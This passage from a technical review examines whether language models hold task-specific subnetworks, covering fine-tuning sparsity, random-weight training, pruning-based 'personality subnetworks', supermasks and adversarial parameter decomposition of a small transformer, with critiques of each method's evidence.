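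Larger networks therefore spread the same task over more weights, just as larger Gemma 3 models need more neurons per token. This is evidence against the idea that a small, self-contained core performs the task and the other weights are spare capacity. The deleted weights may still have included rare specialists, because a test that tolerates a 5% drop in accuracy would not detect their loss.

### Weights that fine-tuning changes

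Fine-tuning offers another way to look for task-specific subnetworks, since researchers can compare a model's weights before and after it learns a task. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) introduced a test called grafting, which copies some of the fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. If $\gamma$ is a mask that marks the weights to copy, the grafted model is

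$$\bar\theta(\gamma)=\gamma\odot\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The skill counts as localised if $\gamma$ marks only a tiny share of the weights and the grafted model still performs about as well as the fine-tuned one. Suppose four weights are (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 2.0) before fine-tuning and (0.5, −1.1, 0.9, 2.0) after. Grafting only the third gives (0.5, −1.2, 0.9, 2.0). The other three weights keep their pretrained values and remain part of the computation, whereas a lottery ticket's mask would set them to zero.

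Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from scores or preferences, changes only a minority of a model's weights, even without a mask. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this training and found that roughly 5–30% of the weights had changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, changed 85–94%. The table shows some of the results. DPO, which the paper counts as reinforcement learning, trains a model to prefer one of two given answers.

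| Model | Training | Close to the model's own output? | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | Yes | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | Reinforcement learning | Yes | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | Yes | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Supervised, on its own filtered answers | Yes | 8.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | No | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | No | 93.2% |

The number of weights that training changes depends less on the algorithm than on the training text. Supervised training changes few weights when the model learns from its own answers, and DPO changes nearly all of them when the answers are unlike anything the model would write. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. An update to few weights may therefore reflect a small change in behaviour, and need not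 mean that a small subnetwork produces the behaviour.

Rounding also affects the count. These models store weights in a 16-bit format in which values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so smaller changes can disappear. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Some weights counted as unchanged may therefore have moved slightly during training. But supervised fine-tuning changes most weights when they are counted the same way, so reinforcement learning evidently moves most of them much less.

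The changed weights are spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly all the weight matrices of every layer. Different runs also tend to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data and the algorithm differed too, the overlap was 59%, compared with 23% expected by chance.

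Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Average test scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than after full training. In the two runs, 94.0% and 90.5% of the final weights matched those of the fully trained models, although much of this agreement comes from the frozen weights, which hardly move in either run. Training only the changed weights was therefore enough to learn these tasks when the rest of the model stayed as it was.

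### Any one per cent will do

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) showed in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* that a small set of weights can be sufficient for learning a task without being special. They randomly selected 1% of the weights in each matrix of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, froze the rest, and trained the selected weights by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems or sort names. They did this with 20 random selections, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Any two selections overlapped by about 0.5% (the weights in both divided by the weights in either), as expected by chance.

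Scores stayed close to those of full training when as few as 0.05% of the weights were trained, but fell sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Training the same number of weights in only the first or last layer worked less well than training a random selection across all layers. The random selections also needed higher learning rates (100 times the usual rate when training 1% of the weights), and training collapsed more often.

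These results are compatible with those of Mukherjee and colleagues. Unrestricted training tends to change some weights more than others, but training can succeed without changing most of those weights. If the weights that usually change were a specialist subnetwork for mathematics, a random 1% of the model would include only about 1% of that subnetwork, and training restricted to that random sample would still succeed by adjusting mostly other weights. The pattern of changes is therefore poor evidence for a specialist subnetwork.

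Adewuyi and colleagues explain their finding by noting that each step of this kind of training changes the model's outputs only slightly. They argue that the useful changes lie in a space of few dimensions. If each dimension involves a great many weights, almost any sufficiently large selection of weights can produce the necessary change. To estimate the number of dimensions, they collected the gradients (the directions in which training pushed the weights) from 150 steps and found an effective rank of about 44.

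The estimate is rough, since 150 gradients can't span more than 150 dimensions in any model. The theory is also better at explaining why many selections of weights work than how large they must be. It requires more than 44 trainable weights, but performance had already dropped sharply at 49,000, so it doesn't predict where training fails.

Pretraining seems to be why the mask can be chosen so freely. Adewuyi and colleagues cite earlier work in which random masks failed on image tasks and only careful pruning found good subnetworks. They also cite a study in which training a random 0.001% of the weights was enough for supervised fine-tuning of language models. A pretrained model already contains most of what a new task requires, so the remaining adjustment can be small. The largest model Adewuyi and colleagues trained has 1.5 billion parameters, and harder tasks might require more trainable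 weights.

### Changed weights and used weights

All the fine-tuning experiments above identify weights that training changes, or could change, to produce a behaviour. The mixture claim is about the weights that the behaviour uses, which can be a very different set.

As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, a sparse update doesn't make the updated model sparse. Suppose a pretrained network uses a million weights to compute the answer to some kind of question, but then multiplies the result by one more weight, $g=0.01$, so it hardly affects the output. Fine-tuning raises $g$ to 1, and the network starts giving the right answer. The two models differ in only one weight, and grafting that weight onto the pretrained network transfers the entire skill. But the skill uses a million and one weights, and deleting any large part of them would destroy it.

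A weight may also change through small updates at each step without noticeably affecting the new behaviour. Returning changed weights to their earlier values tests what fine-tuning added. Researchers have to ablate weights, including those that never changed, to find out which ones the behaviour uses.

### "Personality subnetworks"

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for weights that a behaviour uses, without any fine-tuning. They gave a model a small sample of text typical of a persona $p$, such as an introvert or an AI that seeks power. For each input $j$ to a layer, they recorded the average size of its activation, $A_j^p$. They then scored the weight $w_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, by

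$$S_{ij}^p=|w_{ij}|\,A_j^p$$

A weight of 0.1 on an input with an average activation of 3 scores 0.3, so it outranks a weight of 0.5 on an input that averages 0.2. If the method deletes a share $\rho$ of the weights, the mask $M^p$ keeps the highest-scoring $1-\rho$ for each output. The model then computes with $W\odot M^p$ instead of $W$. This is the existing pruning method Wanda, with persona text as calibration data. Ye and colleagues also adapted the pruning method SparseGPT. They made "contrastive" versions of both methods, which favour the weights whose inputs differ most between two opposed personas.

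They tested the masked models on questions with two possible answers, one that fits the trait and one that opposes it. The table gives the percentage of answers that fit the trait. Retrieval means adding relevant examples of the persona to the prompt.

| Method | Power-seeking, Llama-2-13B | Power-seeking, Llama-3-8B | Wealth-seeking, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the persona | 41.0% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
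| Retrieval | 45.5% | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| Wanda mask | 51.5% | 57.0% | 54.5% |
| Contrastive SparseGPT mask | 56.5% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.0% |

The masks beat prompting and retrieval in every column but never match fine-tuning. Part of their advantage over prompting may come from damage to the model that merely makes its answers more random. Random answers would score 50%, and the prompted models choose the power-seeking answer less than half the time. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If so, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and the 56.5% for power-seeking in Llama-2-13B is not clearly better than guessing. The result for wealth-seeking is more convincing, as is a third test, on identifying hallucinations, where the same contrastive mask scored 96% and prompting 58.5%.

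Ye and colleagues also made masks for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which are defined by four pairs of opposed traits. The masks for opposed traits were almost the same. On average, they differed by 1.34% for introversion and extraversion, 1.08% for feeling and thinking, 0.76% for judging and perceiving, and 0.75% for intuition and sensing.

These masks seem to have kept 40% of the weights. If the percentages are shares of all mask entries, two opposed masks share 97–98% of the weights they keep. Two random masks that each kept 40% would differ in 48% of their entries. The "introvert" and "extravert" subnetworks are therefore nearly identical, and presumably handle language production in general. That would also explain why masked versions of Llama-3-8B lost only 0.7–2.2 points on two tests of general ability.

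Personality specialists, if any exist here, must be in the roughly 1% of mask entries that differ. Ye and colleagues found that the pairs with the smallest differences were the hardest to switch, which fits the idea that this 1% matters. But a small difference in the mask could also change the model's answers to a personality test without selecting a specialist, since the model may only slightly prefer one answer over another.

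Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this one. The Wanda masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, which are similar traits, overlapped by only 40%, and the SparseGPT masks by 24%. Similar traits should share more weights than opposed ones. Perhaps the masks depend more on the topic or wording of the calibration text than on the trait. The contrastive masks overlapped even less, partly because the method excludes the weights chosen for one persona when it builds the mask for the opposed persona. The low overlap between these masks is therefore no evidence that the dense model separates the two personas.

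Llama-3-8B answers the questionnaire as an ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging) before masking and as an INFP (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving) with the INFP mask. To find where this change arises, Ye and colleagues restored the deleted weights of one layer component at a time. Restoring most attention components made little difference, but restoring one matrix in an early feedforward layer changed the balance of perceiving to judging answers from 15–4 to 6–13. Deleting weights in that matrix was therefore necessary for part of the new personality. This is good causal evidence about the mask, but because the new personality appears only after the weights are deleted, it doesn't show that an INFP subnetwork was already at work in the dense model, or that the model switches between such subnetworks from one input to the next.

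### Masks can create a function

A mask may also give a network an ability it did not have. The clearest evidence comes from untrained networks. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, left a network's random weights unchanged and chose only which ones to delete. They called the masks that made such networks perform well above chance "supermasks". The simplest kind kept the weights that had become large without changing sign in a separately trained copy of the network. Training the mask itself produced better supermasks. The table compares their accuracy on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, each with ten classes.

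| Network | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no mask | about 10% | about 10% |
| Random weights, mask taken from a trained copy | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Random weights, trained mask | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| The same, with surviving weights rescaled | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Trained weights, no mask | 97.7% | 78.3% |

The information about digits comes from the examples used to make the mask, and the random weights supply only the raw material.

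Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give a simple reason why enough raw material is usually available. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork of a random network happens to perform well, and $S$ the number of subnetworks. The probability that none performs well is roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

If $q$ is one in a trillion and $S$ is ten trillion, this is about 0.005%. The number of subnetworks grows so fast with width that a wide random network almost certainly contains good ones. Ramanujan and colleagues found one in a random image classifier by training a score for each weight and keeping the top 30%. The subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A trained network with 21.8 million weights had the same accuracy. The choice of which 30% of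 the original network's 69 million weights to keep can encode about 60 million bits, so the mask itself has plenty of room to hold a solution.

Masking also works on transformers with random weights. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied different masks to a single layer of random weights to create the layers of a translation model. With pretrained word representations, the model reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two translation tests.

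In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) used one random network for up to 2,500 tasks, with a separate trained mask for each. Every task was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. They could also choose the right mask automatically, by blending all the masks and finding which one would most increase the network's confidence if given more weight. Of the results in this section, this one most resembles a mixture of specialists with a router, but it isn't one, because the network itself was never trained and can't do any of the tasks without a mask.

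Researchers can check whether a mask reveals a specialist or creates one by applying the same method to a network with random or shuffled weights. If the masks work equally well on that network, the trained weights contributed nothing specific. This check matters most for masks that researchers optimise on the task. The Wanda masks of Ye and colleagues come from a fixed formula and one average per input, so they have much less freedom to create an ability.

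For personality masks, the greater risk is that any pruning shifts the model's answers. When Ye and colleagues asked whether profit is a company's most important goal, the prompted model's answer was yes, with the caveat that it shouldn't be the only goal. The Wanda-masked model's answer was yes without the caveat. Pruning might remove such caveats whatever the calibration text. Random masks and masks based on neutral text could test this if they deleted the same share of weights. Ye and colleagues compared their masks with prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning, but not with either of these.

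A stronger test is to invert the mask, as Csordás and colleagues did, by deleting the weights it selects and keeping the rest. Deleting an entire personality subnetwork would disable the model, so the test would delete only the 1% or so of weights that distinguish one trait from its opposite. If the model then lost that trait and little else, those weights would have been specialised for it before anyone applied a mask. An untrained network would fail this test because it has no abilities to lose.

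## Splitting the weights into parts that are rarely used

Masks can only separate subnetworks that have weights of their own, and in a network with superposition they may not. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of pieces, each of which can involve every weight in a matrix, and looks for a sum in which few pieces matter on any one input. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

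The last matrix maps the input $(1,1)$ to zero, and the matrix before it maps $(1,-1)$ to zero, so each of these inputs uses only one of the two pieces. But all four original weights affect the output on both inputs, so no mask on individual weights could find this structure.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, describes it as a sort of "model unmerging", as if the network had started out as a giant mixture of experts.

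### From attributions to ablations

The earliest version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in 2025. It trains a set of components, each as large as the whole network, to add up to the original weights. On each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output, runs only the $k$ most influential ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output. It also penalises complicated components.

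In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain why APD is hard to apply to larger models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, without knowing how many components a real model uses on an input. APD also uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are often poor. Their method, SPD, uses much smaller components and judges them by ablation. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that had been too difficult for APD.

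*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a complete small language model with a stricter version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### How adversarial decomposition works

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l=\sum_{c}U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top+\Delta^l$$

Each term $U^l_c(V^l_c)^\top$ is one piece, a rank-one matrix that measures its input along one direction, $V^l_c$, and writes the result along another, $U^l_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The leftover term $\Delta^l$ makes the sum exact by adding whatever the pieces miss. The method treats this term as unimportant on every input, so the pieces have to reproduce the network's output without it.

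A separate network, here called the selector, estimates the *causal importance* $g$ of every piece at every position in the text. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay whole. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the piece, completely or partly, without changing the model's output. To test these estimates, VPD multiplies each piece by

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

and compares the output with the original. A piece with $g=1$ always keeps its full strength, one with $g=0.2$ can have any strength from 0.2 to 1, and one with $g=0$ can have any strength at all.

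The output should stay the same for every combination of values of $r$, which is a much stricter requirement than keeping it the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. If two pieces do the same job, either can be removed but not both, so at least one must count as important.

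Without this rule, the method could produce a decomposition unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for each training example, chosen to give the right output on that example and marked as important only there. Running only the important component would reproduce every output, but the components would just be a lookup table. Partly restoring the other components would ruin the output, so the rule excludes this decomposition.

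VPD can't try every combination, so it chooses them in two ways. In stochastic ablation, each $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In adversarial ablation, an optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible. Random sampling alone was not enough, because the optimiser could still find combinations that made the model worse than random guessing.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

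$$L=\tfrac12L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\tfrac12L_{\mathrm{stoch}}+\beta_1L_{\mathrm{imp}}+\beta_2L_{\mathrm{freq}}+\beta_3L_{\Delta}$$

$L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{stoch}}$ are the KL divergences between the original output and the output under each kind of ablation. $L_\Delta$ is the average squared size of the leftover weights. The other two terms reward sparsity. For a batch with $N$ positions, let $s_c=\sum_t|g_{t,c}|^p$, which is roughly the number of positions $t$ at which piece $c$ matters. Then

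$$L_{\mathrm{imp}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c,\qquad L_{\mathrm{freq}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which increasingly favours importances of exactly zero over small ones. $L_{\mathrm{imp}}$ penalises the total number of uses, and $L_{\mathrm{freq}}$ adds a penalty for concentrating those uses in a few pieces.

### Sixty-four circuits in 21 neurons

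Bushnaq and colleagues use a toy network to explain why VPD needs the frequency term. The network uses only one of its 64 circuits at a time, but its layers are 21 neurons wide, so the average neuron in a layer must serve at least three circuits. A search for separate groups of neurons would therefore fail to separate the circuits.

Decomposing the weights can miss the circuits too. In each layer, they form eight groups of eight, and the circuits in a group start or end at exactly the same neurons. If eight circuits all read the direction $v$ and write to $u_1,\dots,u_8$, their matrices add up to

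$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_i v^\top=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_i\Big)v^\top$$

The sum is also a rank-one matrix, so a decomposition can treat the whole group as one piece that matters whenever any of its circuits is active. The decomposition can then produce eight pieces instead of 64.

$L_{\mathrm{imp}}$ does nothing to prevent this. Suppose 6,400 inputs use all the circuits equally often. Eight merged pieces would each be used 800 times, and 64 separate pieces would each be used 100 times, so the total is 6,400 uses either way. Before division by $N$, $L_{\mathrm{freq}}$ is about 61,700 for the merged pieces ($6{,}400\times\log_2 801$) and 42,600 for the separate ones ($6{,}400\times\log_2 101$), so it favours splitting the merged pieces.

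The problem also occurs outside toy networks. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the piece's input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. One piece in their main decomposition responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts, many of them scientific. The number of pieces is therefore not a count of separate circuits.

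### Results on a small language model

The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 stayed in use. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. At each position in the text, an average of 205 pieces had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those in use.

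| Layer | Pieces in use | Pieces that matter per position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Even if all 205 pieces came from the larger feedforward matrices, they would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers. That is less than 3% of the weights that VPD decomposed, which on its own suggests very sparse use. But the model becomes much worse when it runs on only those pieces. The last column of the next table shows how far through its training the original model had the same loss.

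| What the model runs on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All pieces, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The "unimportant" pieces therefore matter a good deal together. Removing them raises the loss by about 8.5%, roughly three times the 2.9% that inneratom-ai allowed when counting neurons. To meet that stricter limit, the model would need more than these 205 pieces per position. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they could easily have lowered the loss by training directly with the unimportant pieces removed, but then a low loss would no longer have shown that the pieces reflect the original computation.

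Adversarial ablation does more damage. The optimiser can change only the pieces that the selector marks as unimportant, and it has to use the same setting for a whole batch of 128 passages. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the output matches the original less well than uniform guessing would.

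Failing this test doesn't prove the decomposition is wrong. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise that mostly cancels out. Suppose 100 of them each add or subtract 0.1 at random. The total is typically about 1 in size, but an optimiser that removes only the negative contributions leaves about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't want complete robustness. They made the optimiser use one setting for many passages so that it would have to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in each passage. This makes the optimiser's success harder to dismiss. They expect better decompositions to hold up for longer.

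The selector is also large, with published dimensions that imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. It receives activations from every layer and from both earlier and later positions in the text, while the router in an MoE model receives only the current token's representation. The result therefore shows that a selector can identify the important pieces after the model has run, but not that the dense model contains anything like a router that chooses them.

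### How often pieces matter and what they do

On average, a piece in use matters on 2.1% of tokens, but individual pieces vary widely. In attention, each token has a *query* and a *key*, and the match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much information moves between them. In layer 1's attention, one query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly weakens this effect in every attention head that had shown it. Another key piece matters on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, line breaks and common linking words. The decomposition therefore has an equivalent of a shared expert, alongside pieces that matter in narrower circumstances.

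One of the narrower pieces, query piece 308, responds strongly to most uses of verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". But it matters mainly in phrases like "it is" and "there are", and usually not in "she was", because it works together with two key pieces. One responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If none of these words has appeared, the query piece has nothing to match and hardly affects attention. The matching is imprecise, since a verb can also match an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

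Causal tests on other pieces support this kind of specialisation. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two feedforward pieces lowers this to 0.046, and the model shifts towards other closing symbols such as a round bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a task that looked favourable. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning a single piece specific to German worked better than fine-tuning the wider selection tried first.

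### How many pieces one prediction needs

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces responsible in two ways. In one, they only required the chosen pieces to give the right answer with all the others removed. Six pieces were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

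When the other pieces were adversarially ablated, however, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they can't suppress other computations that would lead to different words. When the researchers required the prediction to hold under adversarial ablation, they had to keep 150 pieces, and the probability was still only 0.443. They suspect that many published subnetworks have the same weakness, because most such studies test a subnetwork only with everything else fully removed. This objection might affect the neuron community study's finding that ten neurons largely preserved a prediction.

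The same two methods also give some evidence about grouping. For "The prince lost", the adversarial method kept 160 pieces, 95 of which were also among the 150 kept for the princess sentence, at the same positions. The pieces that respond to the verb are in both sets, but those that represent femaleness are not. This looks more like recombining reusable parts, as in the free layer of 1,000 neurons, than choosing between two self-contained blocks. But the two sentences are so similar that even a network made of blocks might use mostly the same blocks for both.

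### Whether the pieces form larger components

Each piece belongs to a single matrix, so any specialist that spans several layers must be a cluster of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues form clusters by starting with every piece on its own and merging those that matter at the same positions. They look for the clustering with the lowest description cost,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i)$$

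where $k$ is the number of clusters, $s_i$ is how often cluster $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it. Merging shortens the list of active clusters, but it also means that using any part of a cluster counts as using all of it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the price of that waste.

The outcome depends heavily on $\alpha$. Suppose two pieces matter equally often, and let $q$ be the probability that one matters when the other does. In a large set of clusters, merging them lowers the cost if

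$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2}$$

With 10,000 clusters, the method would merge pieces that coincide only 13% of the time if $\alpha=1$, but would require them to coincide about 90% of the time if $\alpha=60$. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the clusters, because the individual pieces were already fairly easy to interpret.

The clusters they do describe are small. One joins a piece in layer 1 to two in layer 2, and all three respond to opening angle brackets. Another has four pieces that respond to opening brackets, quotation marks and the start of links. The method also misses pieces that work together at different positions, such as the query and key pieces for "it is". These results offer good examples of specialised pieces but little evidence that they form larger, self-contained subnetworks.

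### What it would find in a network without separate parts

VPD assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. It rewards sparse use, and its frequency term directly rewards rarity. The count of 205 pieces therefore partly reflects the strength of the penalties. Stronger penalties would leave fewer pieces and a worse reconstruction, and weaker ones would do the opposite. To judge what we can conclude about the model from this result, we need to know what VPD would return for weights without sparsely used mechanisms.

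Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix $W$ of random numbers. If the inputs are Gaussian, each one has components in every direction, so a small set of pieces of $W$ can't accurately reproduce the layer's output. VPD would have to mark most pieces as important or leave large errors, and either result would show that the layer is not separable.

Now suppose that every input is one of the 1,000 standard basis vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{1000}$. The same random matrix can be written as

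$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}(We_i)\,e_i^\top$$

On the input $e_3$, only the third piece gives a nonzero output. Removing any combination of the other 999 doesn't change the result, so the decomposition is exact and withstands every adversarial ablation while using 0.1% of its pieces at a time. But the weights are random, so all the sparsity comes from the inputs. Similarly, the advantage of Boix-Adsera's imitation mixtures disappeared when the inputs were Gaussian.

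Real activations seem to combine a few directions from a large dictionary, which puts them somewhere between these two cases. VPD would therefore probably find some sparse use even in a layer with random weights. As with masks, a suitable baseline would be to shuffle the trained weights, decompose the shuffled matrix on the same inputs, and compare how many pieces each matrix needs for the same accuracy. If the trained matrix needs far fewer, training must have organised the weights to suit the inputs.

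Bushnaq and colleagues' controls address a different concern, whether the pieces are arbitrary products of the method. When they ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of pieces available, the number in use stayed at 6,500–7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). Transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate feedforward layers, used nearly all their capacity. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't divide the weights further just because more pieces are available. But the random matrix above would also pass this test, because it would use 1,000 pieces however many it was given.

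Repeated runs agreed only partly. When the researchers matched each piece with the most similar one from a run with another random seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, up from 0.01 before training, where 1 means identical. Training therefore makes the pieces from different runs more similar, but the runs don't arrive at the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the pieces from a single run can't be treated as the network's real experts, even if each has a clear role.

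Tests on toy networks with known mechanisms show that the method can find separate parts that exist, but not how often it reports parts that don't. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes one way such false reports can arise. Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 pieces were active, and suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. But with so little text, most pieces are free, and training can write a new, smaller computation into them instead of describing the original one. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that the new pieces had to work with the original weights. The risk is similar to that of a mask creating a function, and it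 is greatest when the text covers little of what the model can do.

Compensation affects VPD as well as other ablation tests, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) also warns about it. VPD accounts for compensation only to the extent that its optimiser finds the combinations of ablations that disable both a part and its replacement.

### Methods for larger models

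In May 2026, the VPD researchers wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, in a post also released on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Two papers later that year decomposed larger models, but only by dropping some of VPD's requirements.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero, $W\approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few input dimensions and writes to a few output dimensions. The method chooses the entries to minimise the error on a small sample of activations, and a variant uses only the weights. The method has no selector, so it uses every unit on every input. To find a circuit, the researchers rank the units by their effect on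 a task, keep the highest-ranked ones, and hold the others at their average activity.

Yan and colleagues tested this method on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. At the same loss, it generally needed fewer connections per circuit than transcoders or a modified form of VPD, and less than 1% of the data they needed. An exact factorisation with dense factors didn't have this advantage, so it must come from the sparse connections. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated, and they had to fine-tune the remaining entries. The results show that a few sparsely connected units can carry out a task. They are weaker evidence about conditional use, because the units stay the same for all inputs and the researchers choose which ones to keep for a whole task.

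Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, keep VPD's rank-one pieces but tie each one to a feature of the model's activations. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the pieces together with a sparse autoencoder, and each piece runs only when its feature is present. ASPD trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the whole model's, which makes training easier in deep networks. They tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

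To check whether the pieces had clear roles, they showed a language model four passages on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models. Removing VPD's pieces was also no more precise than removing random ones, whereas ASPD's edits aimed at a single feature in Qwen-3-8B were 6.7 times as precise as random edits. Yan and colleagues couldn't compare circuits using VPD's original form because it never matched the model closely enough. However, both groups applied VPD to single matrices, and it needs careful tuning for each new model. Their results cast doubt on whether VPD is ready for large models, but not on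 what it found in the small one.

ASPD's success is weaker evidence for the mixture claim than it seems from the scores, because Cao and colleagues set the average number of active pieces to 32 per token in advance. That setting is why, on average, fewer than 0.1% of the 36,864 pieces available for the Qwen matrix are active at a time. They also dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the output survive ablation in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests.

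| Method | Largest model | What is sparse | Must add up to the weights | Must survive any ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million parameters, all layers | Pieces that matter per position | Yes, with a leftover term | Yes, approximately |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | 27 billion, one matrix | Connections of each unit | Approximately | No |
| ASPD | 8 billion, one matrix | Pieces active per token, set in advance | No | No |

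Cao and colleagues note that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition describes the model's mechanisms. ASPD uses the activations to choose one. The sparsity of its decomposition therefore comes from the features in the activations, and a matrix of random weights could look just as sparse if it received the same inputs.

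## Training experiments with known tasks or imposed sparsity

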